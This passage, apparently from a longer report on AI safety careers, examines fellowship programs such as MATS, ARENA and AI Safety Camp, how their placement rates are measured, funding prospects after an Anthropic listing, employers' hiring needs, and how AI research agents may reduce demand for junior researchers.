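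Żurek found no solid evidence that the field lacks founders. Incubators, which give new organisations advice and early money, have not reported a shortage of promising people. She guesses that the field could use more founders, but allows that there may already be enough potential ones and too little support for them. Founders usually need a reputation to win a grant or a place in an incubator, and they normally build one through research fellowships. The proposed remedy therefore depends on the same selective route that Clay criticises.

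### Training people for other work

Redirecting some training would be easier than founding a hundred organisations. Programs for people outside research are still small, but there are more of them than when Clay counted. The Tarbell Fellowship trains journalists to cover AI, and its fellows work in ordinary newsrooms, so it creates opportunities outside the organisations that are short of supervisors. 80,000 Hours also recommends the Generator Residency, which gives people with general skills three months to launch a new idea. Astra's field-building track gave Żurek a mentor and six months to learn the field, and she can't imagine having become useful without something like it.

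cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists two results of the Generator Residency: a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and an intensive program in Washington for technical people moving into policy. Some of the new founders, in other words, have responded to a shortage of jobs by starting more training programs. These two may still help, because they aim at experienced people and at subjects where employers say they need staff. But every new program also adds to the number of people looking for work.

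Training people for a job doesn't guarantee that they will take it. Kairos runs the Pathfinder Fellowship for students who build university AI safety groups. Most participants so far have gone on to research, although their experience suited them to field-building. 80,000 Hours lists some of the reasons: field-building has lower median pay than technical work, the route into it is unclear, and employers outside AI safety may not see why it matters. Moving from research into field-building is also easier than the reverse, so a cautious graduate who could do either has a reason to try research first.

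A three-month program can teach a graduate how the field works, but it is too short to teach them how to run the finances of an organisation that is doubling in size. Employers most want people who have done such work elsewhere for years. For these roles, the case for preparing outside the field is strong, and the programs' main task is to help people who already have the experience move into AI safety.

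### More money

More money could pay for more jobs, and the field's funders have expected a lot of it. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, and that the next wave of such money depended on AI companies going public.

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, traced three sources of charitable money. The first is a company fund holding 5% of Anthropic's shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic had not said when the fund would start paying out. The second is an estimated $23 billion in shares pledged by employees, which the company will match with about $53 billion more. The third is the seven cofounders, who have said they will give away 80% of their holdings, but their pledges aren't binding and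 they have not chosen recipients.

Almost none of this had reached charities by late November. Most shareholders can't sell until mid-May 2027, 180 days after 18 November, unless the company lifts the restriction early after its first-quarter results. The cofounders may have to wait a full year for some of their shares. Many employees will put their shares into donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants later and have no deadline for paying out. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found that nonprofits were not counting on immediate money.

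The listing had therefore not yet visibly changed funding for AI safety jobs. Most of the money Anthropic had already committed went elsewhere, including $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, $200 million for work on AI's effects on employment, and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in charities to help the charities use AI. Anthropic had also given $40 million in 2026 to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

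Organisations may change their hiring because they expect more money, before it arrives. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected more donations for such work. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the organisation might grow a lot because it wanted to spend faster. Neither the commitment nor his statement shows that it has funded more AI safety jobs.

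When the money arrives, there could easily be enough. At an assumed cost of $250,000 a year for each post, 1,000 more posts would cost $250 million a year, or about 1% of the value of the shares that employees have pledged. The employees will decide how much goes to AI safety, and many of them also care about global health or animal welfare. But if supervisors, operations staff and grantmakers remain scarce, the money will do little for junior fellows until organisations have spent it on those people. Hanna would finish a summer 2027 fellowship only a few months after most employees could first sell, probably before many new posts had opened.

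Jobs paid for in this way would also depend on the AI industry's share prices. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted thought the chance was "not that low", and quoted an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude. Chen suspects that most of the field's large funders would lose money together, because their wealth is tied to AI. If so, a crash would cut AI safety jobs at the same time as machine learning jobs in industry, and fellows who lost safety jobs could not count on finding industry ones.

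## Whether fellowships bring in people who would not have come anyway

Most of a fellowship's alumni can go on to AI safety jobs without the fellowship making the field any larger, because they might have entered it anyway. Where fellows outnumber jobs, each fellow hired may also have displaced an applicant who would have done the job just as well. Programs usually advertise a placement rate, the share of alumni who later work in AI safety, and each program decides what counts.

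In its call for the winter 2026 round, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had cofounded start-ups in the field. It didn't explain how it counted them. A few months later, in its call for summer 2026, MATS gave the figure as "about 80%" of all its alumni. This claim is looser because about three-quarters of fellows go on to an extension, so MATS may still be paying some of the people it counts.

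### What the 80% may include

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the people who replied, 78% were working on making AI systems safe, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing independent research, which usually means living on grants. Independent researchers have entered the field, but they have no manager and must find new funding when a grant runs out. One of the 72 was working on making AI more capable. Two more alumni gave that answer but replied too late for MATS to include them in the statistics.

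The gap between being in the field and having a job is wider in MATS's follow-up of its spring 2024 extension. About five months after the extension ended, 18 of the 36 fellows answered questions, and 11 of those 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety. Six of the 18 were independent researchers, four were doing PhDs, three had no work, and about three had found jobs at established organisations. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who planned to do so and succeeded. One person joined such a company, but in a technical role outside safety. Some fellows listed doing MATS again as their best realistic option.

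A PhD student may well count as a success in a placement rate. If Hanna took the fellowship and then started the PhD she had postponed, MATS could reasonably include her among its alumni in AI safety, although she would have done both things she was choosing between.

Christopher Clay's dataset covers more programs in less depth. He went through 647 public profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal, and judged that about 80% were still in AI safety. He extracted the data with AI tools and used his own judgment, without a formal definition, to decide who qualified. He asks readers to treat the result as a rough indication. By his count, 11.1% had gone on to another fellowship. The share was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, which suggests that people use ERA as a step to other programs. He estimated that about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside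 their safety teams.

Clay could only find people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, who he estimates are a third to a half of all alumni. People who have left the field have less reason to keep the fellowship on their profiles. If he found half of the alumni, and the rest are only half as likely to be in AI safety, the true share in the field would be 60%.

### Who answers the surveys

The same problem affects MATS's figures. MATS surveyed about 157 alumni and 85 did not respond, a response rate of 46%. If none of the 85 were working on AI safety, the share for all alumni would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but alumni with good career news were probably more willing to respond, so the true share is probably below the 78% found among respondents.

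MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Its analysts warn that the results are best read as an upper bound, because people chose whether to take part and engaged and successful alumni are heavily overrepresented. They also broke down 106 of the replies by cohort. Adding up the cohorts in their table gives 95% of these alumni at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a leading AI company, so at least three in four would have to be at both. Perhaps MATS counted the companies as safety organisations too, but 81% is still hard to believe, since Clay found that most alumni who stayed in the field worked for nonprofits. In their summary of the same data, MATS's analysts put the share at safety organisations at 50–80% or more.

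The 2025 survey is more useful on how the program helped. Alumni could give several answers, and 32 credited MATS with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger résumé or a reference may only put one candidate ahead of another, unless it persuades an employer to fill a job that would otherwise have stayed empty.

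In the 2024 survey, MATS also asked alumni what would have happened without it. Of those who answered, 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened, though MATS combined these two quite different answers into one figure. The most common publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, where anyone can post. Ten percent thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Eight percent thought it had made the work much better.

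Some alumni were not sure that the fellowship was better than what they would otherwise have done. A machine learning engineer thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Another probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure the change was for the better. Such answers are rare in the published evidence because programs mostly ask about benefits.

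### Looking for people who changed direction

ARENA's report on its May and June 2026 bootcamp includes surveys of the 26 people who finished, taken at the start and end. On a ten-point scale, participants' ratings of their own skill rose from 3.7 to 6.4 in interpretability and from 3.7 to 7.3 in testing language models. They guessed that learning the material alone would have taken them nearly ten weeks, about twice as long as the course. One wrote that the time saved mattered less than having the structure and motivation to do it at all.

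Six of the 26 ARENA participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up when they left, and all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which had come about through attending ARENA. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", though neither person had an offer yet. Eight participants had already been in AI safety jobs, independent research or fellowships before they arrived. The survey was taken on the last day of the course, which is too early to show its effect on anyone's career, and ARENA expects a fuller picture over the following months.

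Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* is the most careful attempt to find people whose careers changed. The camp's organisers commissioned it and Arb's two directors had attended the camp, as the assessment discloses. Sam Holton, who investigated independently of the directors, traced 101 participants from three online camps through their public records, so he did not depend on who answered a survey.

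Holton first found 21 people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something since, not counting the camp project and anything that followed from it. He then removed everyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they could easily have entered the field without the camp. That left eight people, or 7.9%, who plausibly changed direction. He considers Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, a typical case.

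A survey gave Holton a wider range. Four of the 24 people who replied (17%) called the camp pivotal, and eight more called it a nudge in a direction they were already taking. If none of the participants who didn't reply had changed direction, the pivotal cases would be 1.6% of all 249. Arb Research settled on a share of 5–10%, with 70% confidence. That put the cost of each new researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000, compared with an average of $53,000 for a year's grant to someone retraining in AI safety. The number surprised Holton, who had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed.

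His method misses people who moved into operations or policy without publishing, and it still credits the camp with people who would have started publishing anyway. But 71% of the camp alumni who answered the survey were working on AI safety or had a side project in it. A program that reported only that figure would look about nine times as effective as one that reported the 7.9%.

The table compares looser and stricter measures for the same groups.

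| Group | Looser measure | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni, 2021–23 (72 replies) | 78% work on AI safety, some independently | 49% have a job or internship in it |
| MATS extension fellows, spring 2024 (18 replies) | 61% work full-time on AI safety | About 17% work at established organisations |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 (26 finishers) | 23% have a full-time job agreed | None received the offer after the course began |
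| AI Safety Camp, three online camps (101 people traced) | 21% began publishing on AI or AI safety | 8% plausibly changed direction |

#### Earlier influences

People may decide to enter AI safety well before they apply for a fellowship. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, mostly AI, or seemed likely to. Respondents named the four most important influences on their careers, without a list to choose from. A quarter named a university group and 20% named 80,000 Hours. Only 2% named MATS, but it had been running for less than two years and most respondents could not have taken part. 60% named at least one program that the grantmaker's team funded.

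This is good evidence that programs influence careers, but it comes from a funder assessing its own grants and leaves out everyone who took part in the same programs and then went elsewhere. It also shows how hard it is to credit a single program. One researcher joined a reading group on AI safety at Harvard, met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood at the group's retreat, did MATS at Redwood and then stayed to work there. The reading group and MATS could each count him as a success, and he might have needed both. Clay found that more than a fifth of fellows had done at least one other fellowship, so adding up the programs' placements would count many people twice.

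### The audit of 17 programs

In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 of the field's training programs, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, SPAR, BlueDot Impact, Astra and Anthropic's fellowship. She used AI to find and extract their published results, then checked every figure against the original page.

| What she looked for | Programs that had published it |
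|---|---|
| Any comparison group, or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 of 17 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 of 17 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 of 17 |
| A response rate for the survey behind the headline figure | 2 of 17 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 of 17 |

The highest placement rates had the least evidence behind them. LASR Labs reported 90% only in recruitment posts, and the Talos Fellowship reported 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact, which had raised $35 million, wrote that 25% of its graduates landed "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term or giving the number of graduates. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only program to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp had commissioned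 it because its fundraising was struggling, and that better-funded programs had less reason to do so.

MATS was one of the most open programs in the audit, and it also supplies most of the evidence on this question. It ran the two alumni surveys and the extension follow-up, and its alumni make up a third of the profiles in Clay's dataset. Clay also used MATS's own 80% figure to check whether 80% was plausible. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times, but it has never published those investigations. The public evidence therefore comes largely from one of the most selective programs, mostly from its own reports, and may be of little use to an applicant to a newer fellowship.

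#### Two conditions for growth

Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field larger only if the person would not have got there without the program and the job would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

Two fellowship programs can advertise the same placement rate but add very different numbers of people to the field. Suppose each has 100 alumni, 80 of whom find AI safety jobs. If 40% of those 80 in the first program would not otherwise have entered the field, and half of their jobs would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone clearly weaker, the program has added 80 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 16 people. If the shares in the second program are 10% and a quarter, it has added two.

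Surveys of alumni are evidence only about whether those alumni would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters was most struck by MATS's 2024 survey, in which 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She thinks people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field on their own, so MATS may partly be measuring how well it selects participants. This inference is plausible but not certain, because someone willing to work unpaid for a mentor may still be unable to find one, which was the hard part before the programs existed.

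Employers would have to say whether someone else would have filled a fellow's job. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation, 80,000 Hours, that had come close to asking them. It reported 15 cases in which its headhunting led an organisation to hire someone it wasn't otherwise considering. She suggests asking managers, when they hire a fellow, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the fellow had not applied. She expects displacement to be common among junior researchers, given the number of fellows counted in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

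Displacement matters less for people who create their own work. An independent researcher or the founder of a new organisation doesn't fill a job that someone else could have had, so the 29% of MATS alumni who were working independently may include some of the people the programme most clearly added to the field, even though they look like its weaker placements. But they do compete for grants. Arb Research made the same point about AI Safety Camp, whose new researchers are most valuable when a university or a company pays for their later work. If the funder that trained them also has to support them, the gain is only how much better their project is than the one that narrowly missed out on funding.

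### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

Fellowship programs reject most of their applicants and already have scores and contact details for them. Thomas-Walters proposes using these records to compare people who just got in with people who just missed. Selection is noisy enough that the two groups should be very similar. As evidence of this noise, she cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The senior researcher had at first judged the two who turned out strongest to be "somewhat above average" and "below average". Kidd had earlier written that many rejected MATS applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers who could not find better options, which also suggests they would make a fair comparison.

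A regression discontinuity design plots applicants' later career outcomes against their application scores. People with higher scores tend to do better with or without the program, so the line should slope gently upwards. If it jumps at the admission cutoff, the program is the most likely cause, because nothing else changes suddenly at that score. Researchers have used this method to study early-career grants and a start-up accelerator.

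Her main measure would be whether a person was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Both are mostly public, so nobody would have to answer a survey. Programs collected the scores to choose fellows, so she says they would need fresh consent or a documented legal justification to use them in research, and would have to hide individuals' identities.

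#### How many people it takes

If the people being compared are alike, the number needed on each side of the cutoff is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Comparing fellows with near-misses, the applicants who narrowly missed a place, requires (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² people in each group, where p₁ is the share of fellows who end up in AI safety and p₂ is the share of near-misses who do. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the shares are 80% for fellows and 60% for near-misses, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04, or about 78 people in each group.

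| Fellows in AI safety | Near-misses in AI safety | People needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 36 |
| 80% | 60% | 78 |
| 80% | 70% | 290 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,090 |

A full discontinuity analysis needs more people than this, because the analyst also has to estimate the slope. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people a round and ARENA takes under 30, and only some of them were near the cutoff, so either program would need years to gather enough people alone. Thomas-Walters therefore wants programs to pool their data, though the pooled result would describe fellowships in general and make it harder to tell which ones worked. Kairos is building a shared database of participants and applicants who agree to be in it, which could supply much of what she needs.

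MATS could come closest to testing this by itself. It put 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026, so two rounds of that size would give enough near-misses to detect a 20-point difference. But MATS has no single cutoff score for its places, because the composite score only screens empirical applicants and mentors make the final choice. MATS found that mentors almost never ranked applicants from the bottom tenths of those who reached them, so applicants just above the composite cutoff are almost as unlikely to become fellows as those just below it. Comparing the last people each mentor accepted with the first people on the waiting list would be more useful.

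Near-misses may also reapply or join another fellowship: about a quarter of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before, and a strong applicant rejected by MATS may get into Astra or ERA. If 30% of the near-misses went through an equally good fellowship soon afterwards, a true difference of 20 points would shrink to 14, and the study would need about 155 people on each side. It would then measure what MATS adds beyond a person's next best option. That figure is more relevant to an applicant who already has other offers, but a funder deciding whether fellowships should exist at all would want the 20-point figure.

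Another objection is that the design measures the wrong people. Someone who works with ML4Good, another training program, argued that it runs its courses mainly for the best three of 15 participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined, so a study comparing the fifteenth person with the sixteenth would miss the ones who matter most. Thomas-Walters agreed that her estimate would apply only near the cutoff, and that it would help a funder choose between 60 and 70 places more than it would help them decide whether to fund the program at all. But she pointed out that outstanding applicants are the most likely to have succeeded without help, so the program may make the most difference to the people who only just got in.

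### Kidd's replies

Kidd's main answer to the audit was that MATS aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason they enter the field. It therefore deliberately picks the strongest applicants and gives them whatever they need. He argued that these people would presumably take a full-time job at a good safety organisation if offered one, since MATS pays less and is less prestigious.

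Speed could be worth a lot even if every fellow would have come anyway. If each of 120 fellows starts useful work six months sooner, the field gains 60 years of work. If instead a fifth of them would never have come, and those 24 people stay for five years each, the gain is 120 years, or 72 if their work matters for only three more years. So the shorter the time available, the stronger Kidd's argument becomes. Both gains assume that the fellows don't displace anyone.

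Thomas-Walters replied that a program that aims for speed is easier to test, because the date someone starts her first AI safety job is public. MATS could compare these dates for fellows and applicants it narrowly rejected, rather than asking alumni how much time they think they saved.

Other readers wanted stronger evidence than she had proposed. One suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that this would use up too much time and goodwill. He regards the mentors, who are volunteers, as MATS's most important clients, ahead of the fellows. Mentors choose their own fellows, and the best mentors only want to work with outstanding people. He also expects AGI within a few years, so he thinks a slightly weaker cohort could do lasting damage. The most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and he asked what MATS would do differently once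 it knew the answer.

These are serious objections to a lottery, but Thomas-Walters did not ask for one. Her study would use finished rounds, so no mentor would have to take a fellow they didn't want and no cohort would be weaker. Kidd's warning about 6 to 18 months doesn't apply to 2023 or 2024 applicants, whose results are already available. The study would need some staff time and a decision about past applicants' privacy.

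Kidd also doubted that outside evaluators could judge a program's value. That value ultimately depends on whether the program reduces the risk from advanced AI, which nobody can observe directly, and researchers disagree even about whether some well-known safety techniques have helped. This is a good reason not to treat a job as proof of impact, but programs advertise their placement rates, so they should still check whether participating leads to jobs. Kidd said he would fund an independent evaluator for AI safety if the conflict of interest were not so obvious, and that MATS was working on a new impact analysis.

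The audit prompted ML4Good to publish an assessment it had previously used only to apply for funding. The assessment included a response rate, an estimate for people who had not replied and the full cost of each outcome. It had no comparison group, but the organisers said they would aim to include one for their next cohort.

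## What employers hire for

MATS has twice asked employers what they look for, but almost nobody has asked them the harder question of whom they would have hired in a fellow's place. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman conducted interviews for MATS with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, government bodies and grantmakers.

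Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. He rarely says how many interviewees made a given point, so a reader can't tell a common view from a strongly held one. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, which probably left out employers who have little to do with fellowships. MATS has an interest in finding that fellowships matter, but Teichman also reports complaints about them, which makes the rest of his account easier to believe.

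### Why a shortage of supervisors makes employers selective

Teichman's interviewees said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Technical organisations therefore prefer people who need little supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set their own agenda.

Suppose a team leader has ten hours a week for supervision. A new graduate needs five of them and an experienced researcher needs one, so she can take on two graduates or ten experienced people. Even if graduates cost half as much, she runs out of hours before she runs out of money. A bad hire also uses up hours she can't get back, so she wants strong evidence before making an offer.

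Employers most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or an endorsement from a colleague whose standards they know. They told Teichman that this is more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Some larger organisations were an exception to the pattern because they had people free to supervise, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

This supports Neel Nanda's view that a mentor's reference is a large part of what a fellowship would give Hanna. A reference from her PhD supervisor might count for much less, since one complaint was that "every professor says their students are brilliant".

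But employers want that evidence to show that she can work alone, and a fellow has had little chance to do so. Some told Teichman that three months is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A PhD or several years of engineering would give Hanna more independence, but employers in AI safety might have no good way to see it. A PhD student who spends a summer in a fellowship could have both independence and a trusted reference.

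Employers disagreed about how to improve the programs. Some wanted to watch candidates for longer, while others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Several proposals would change what fellows leave with. One is a standard evaluation in which mentors rate each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would help strong fellows and hurt those who now benefit from vague, warm references.

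### Which researchers employers wanted in 2024 and 2025

Teichman's report updates *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), for which MATS staff interviewed 31 people anonymously in the winter and spring of that year. MATS sorted researchers into three types, and Teichman's report uses the same three.

| Type | What they do | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
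| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly, usually on an existing research agenda | Highest at AI companies' safety teams and small organisations | Still high, but employers expected AI to take over much of the work |
| Connector | Links theory and experiment to create new agendas | Low, except for people with a strong record | Most technical organisations expected it to rise within two years |
| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, and communicates research | Highest at organisations with 10–30 staff | Rising, especially in governance and policy |

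In 2024, the two types of people that employers most wanted, iterators and amplifiers, could prepare well outside AI safety. Iterators had almost always proved themselves in another field, often as fast engineers in industry or academia, though someone hired from outside might still need six months or more of training. Amplifiers could learn to manage people in almost any job, and organisations often hired them with little background in AI safety. Connectors were nearly impossible to hire from outside, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it with others in the field.

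If employers are right that Connectors will become more valuable, time in the field will matter more, and a single fellowship provides only a little of it. MATS wrote that most people need years to develop the skills to contribute, so its program relies heavily on selecting applicants who are already "90 percent of the way there".

Demand from existing employers is also weak evidence of who should start new organisations. One reader of the 2024 report compared asking employers how many Connectors they needed to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that managers, not Iterators, were the team's most important hires. One of the report's writers replied that each manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so an employer can urgently need one manager and still want more Iterators in total. About 18 months after the report, Ryan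 Kidd also favoured Amplifiers, calling them the low-hanging fruit of field-building on the podcast Into AI Safety.

When another reader asked whether the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman said MATS had not formally checked. He thought the three types still made sense but the emphasis was shifting, since AI companies now wanted Iterators with exceptional research taste. That shift took less than two years, and Hanna's PhD would take four to six, so she would be unwise to base that choice on what employers say they will want when she finishes.

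### Whether experience elsewhere transfers

In 2026, a small team of writers interviewed 18 professionals who were seriously trying to enter AI safety, along with seven organisation leaders and people who match candidates with jobs. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law, government and operations. Many found the move the most complicated of their careers, even though employers short of supervisors ought to welcome people who have worked independently for years.

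One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects job. Interviewees said employers spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on a résumé, so one person would need between 6 and 56 hours to read all 670. Employers under that pressure look for signs they recognise, such as a known program or familiarity with the field's vocabulary. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions that tested candidates' knowledge of the community more than their ability to do the job.

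Three organisations said they struggled to interpret credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know which signals mattered. One person with about 15 years in senior digital product jobs met organisations that couldn't think of a use for those skills. Another went through eight hiring stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, for a job managing a small team.

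Employers had some reason to be cautious. One found that several candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Years of experience can therefore mislead employers, and a trial gives them better evidence. But another manager regularly found at least 20 candidates in a round who looked qualified to go further, so good outsiders may seem scarce partly because employers fail to recognise them.

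Most of the professionals came forward after the writers published an earlier article on hiring in AI safety, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented. The writers also didn't separate those who had succeeded from those still trying. Three had won a transition grant or a paid fellowship, and seven had come to feel that continuing was unsustainable. The interviews can't show how often such moves succeed, but they do identify a real obstacle, which is that skills learned elsewhere may transfer well to the job without helping a person get it.

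This qualifies Richard Ngo's argument that contacts outside the movement are worth more than contacts inside it. He was writing about people who already know enough insiders. A professional who knows none may need to meet a few before anyone can judge the rest of her career. If Hanna prepares elsewhere, she could meet them fairly easily through a part-time research project or a later fellowship.

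#### Safety jobs inside AI companies

Hanna's software experience might help her more at a large AI company than at a nonprofit. Teichman found that the leading companies separate safety research from implementation, the work of building safety methods into products. For example, an engineer might have to make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at coding or following ordinary instructions. This work takes senior software engineering skills, and nobody can practise it outside such a company.

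The companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems. A fellow has little chance of getting one directly, though companies do consider fellows for safety research, particularly those with specific expertise such as testing language models. An engineer could instead join the company in another role and transfer later, but she would first do other work, perhaps making models more capable.

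### What AI agents leave for junior researchers

Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior people who carry out technical work to fall within two to five years (between late 2027 and late 2030). Some teams at leading AI companies said agents had already completely changed how they worked. Senior engineers got much more out of the agents because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, which junior engineers often accepted and someone later had to rewrite. So automation may raise the standard for first jobs even where it doesn't eliminate them.

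A year later, agents could do much of the work that organisations once gave to beginners. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. In November, OpenAI published a second account of where its agents' performance remained uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported the main figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

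METR also updated its measurements that month. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on skills that matter for speeding up AI research. METR had originally found that the length of the tasks leading models could complete, measured by how long people take to do them, doubled every four months. The update found that models were still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also tested models on work that depends more on judgment by having them design new tests of AI systems, which its researchers scored.

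| Work | What AI did, autumn 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Checking training runs | Succeeded at 79% of checks | Udinmwen, on OpenAI |
| Research tasks of two to four hours | Completed 46% without help | Udinmwen, on OpenAI |
| Complex inference coding (the software that runs models) | Failed 75% of tasks | Udinmwen, on OpenAI |
| Designing new tests of AI systems | METR's staff found none of them useful | Newsroom America, on METR |

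The last result may not hold for long. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also fell short on broader checks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met its standard for an employee. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought, with some uncertainty, that it probably could not fully automate AI research.

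#### Testing research taste

Employers expect research taste to stay valuable. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of it in *TasteVal* by giving 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, with 40 hours on a powerful chip.

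The best expert on each problem needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus and $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months.

These problems had a clear score, unlike most real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four problems, its advantage over the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts could still see the score, so the model's advantage in a fair comparison would probably be higher than 0.54, and four problems are too few to be sure of the drop.

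Models were also worse than people at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Neither the models nor the experts invented a new method in the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, so the test is no evidence that people keep an advantage at inventing methods.

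TasteVal doesn't measure whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, which is much of what employers mean by taste. Another benchmark, *rTaste* (2026), starts from a published paper and lets the agent choose what to test next. It cites earlier studies in which agents were bad at judging when they had enough evidence.

#### What this means for each of Hanna's offers

If she started the fellowship in mid-2027 and took a six-month extension, she would look for a job in spring 2028, early in the period when employers expect demand for junior technical work to fall. She should worry if her mentor hands her a well-defined project and she spends three months running experiments, because agents are getting good at that kind of work. She would do better to pick a stream where fellows help choose the question, and to practise checking agents' work.

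Agents might also help a fellow learn research taste faster. Adam Gleave argues for a PhD partly because testing an idea can easily take six months. If agents cut that to a few weeks, she could see many more of her ideas succeed or fail, provided she analyses the results herself. Nobody has yet measured whether junior researchers who work this way learn faster or simply accept what the agents tell them, as the junior engineers did.

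The PhD would give her the most practice in choosing problems, the skill AI agents have shown least. But she would finish between 2031 and 2033, after the period Teichman's interviewees were describing, and models may have learned to choose problems by then. She would be safer with a thesis that produces useful safety research early, so she could leave if employers wanted to hire her before she finished.

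The software job has the opposite problem. Experienced engineers gain most from agents, but Hanna would still be fairly junior after two years. She would also enter the job market in mid-2029, in the middle of the expected decline. Agents can already write much of the code, so the job would prepare her well only if she spent it learning to judge and maintain large systems under good senior engineers.

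### Governance jobs

Employers in AI governance described a different gap. They wanted people who understand the substance of policy and have worked in government. Teichman found that many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. People learn much of this only on the job, including when to push a proposal and how to work with someone from the other party. Candidates who did well could accept partial wins and persist through slow, frustrating processes.

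There is less evidence about governance hiring. MATS left governance out of its 2024 report because it doubted that it had enough data, and Teichman interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work. It is still plausible that governance employers prefer direct experience, since an organisation that wants to influence a ministry gains a lot from hiring someone who has worked in one.

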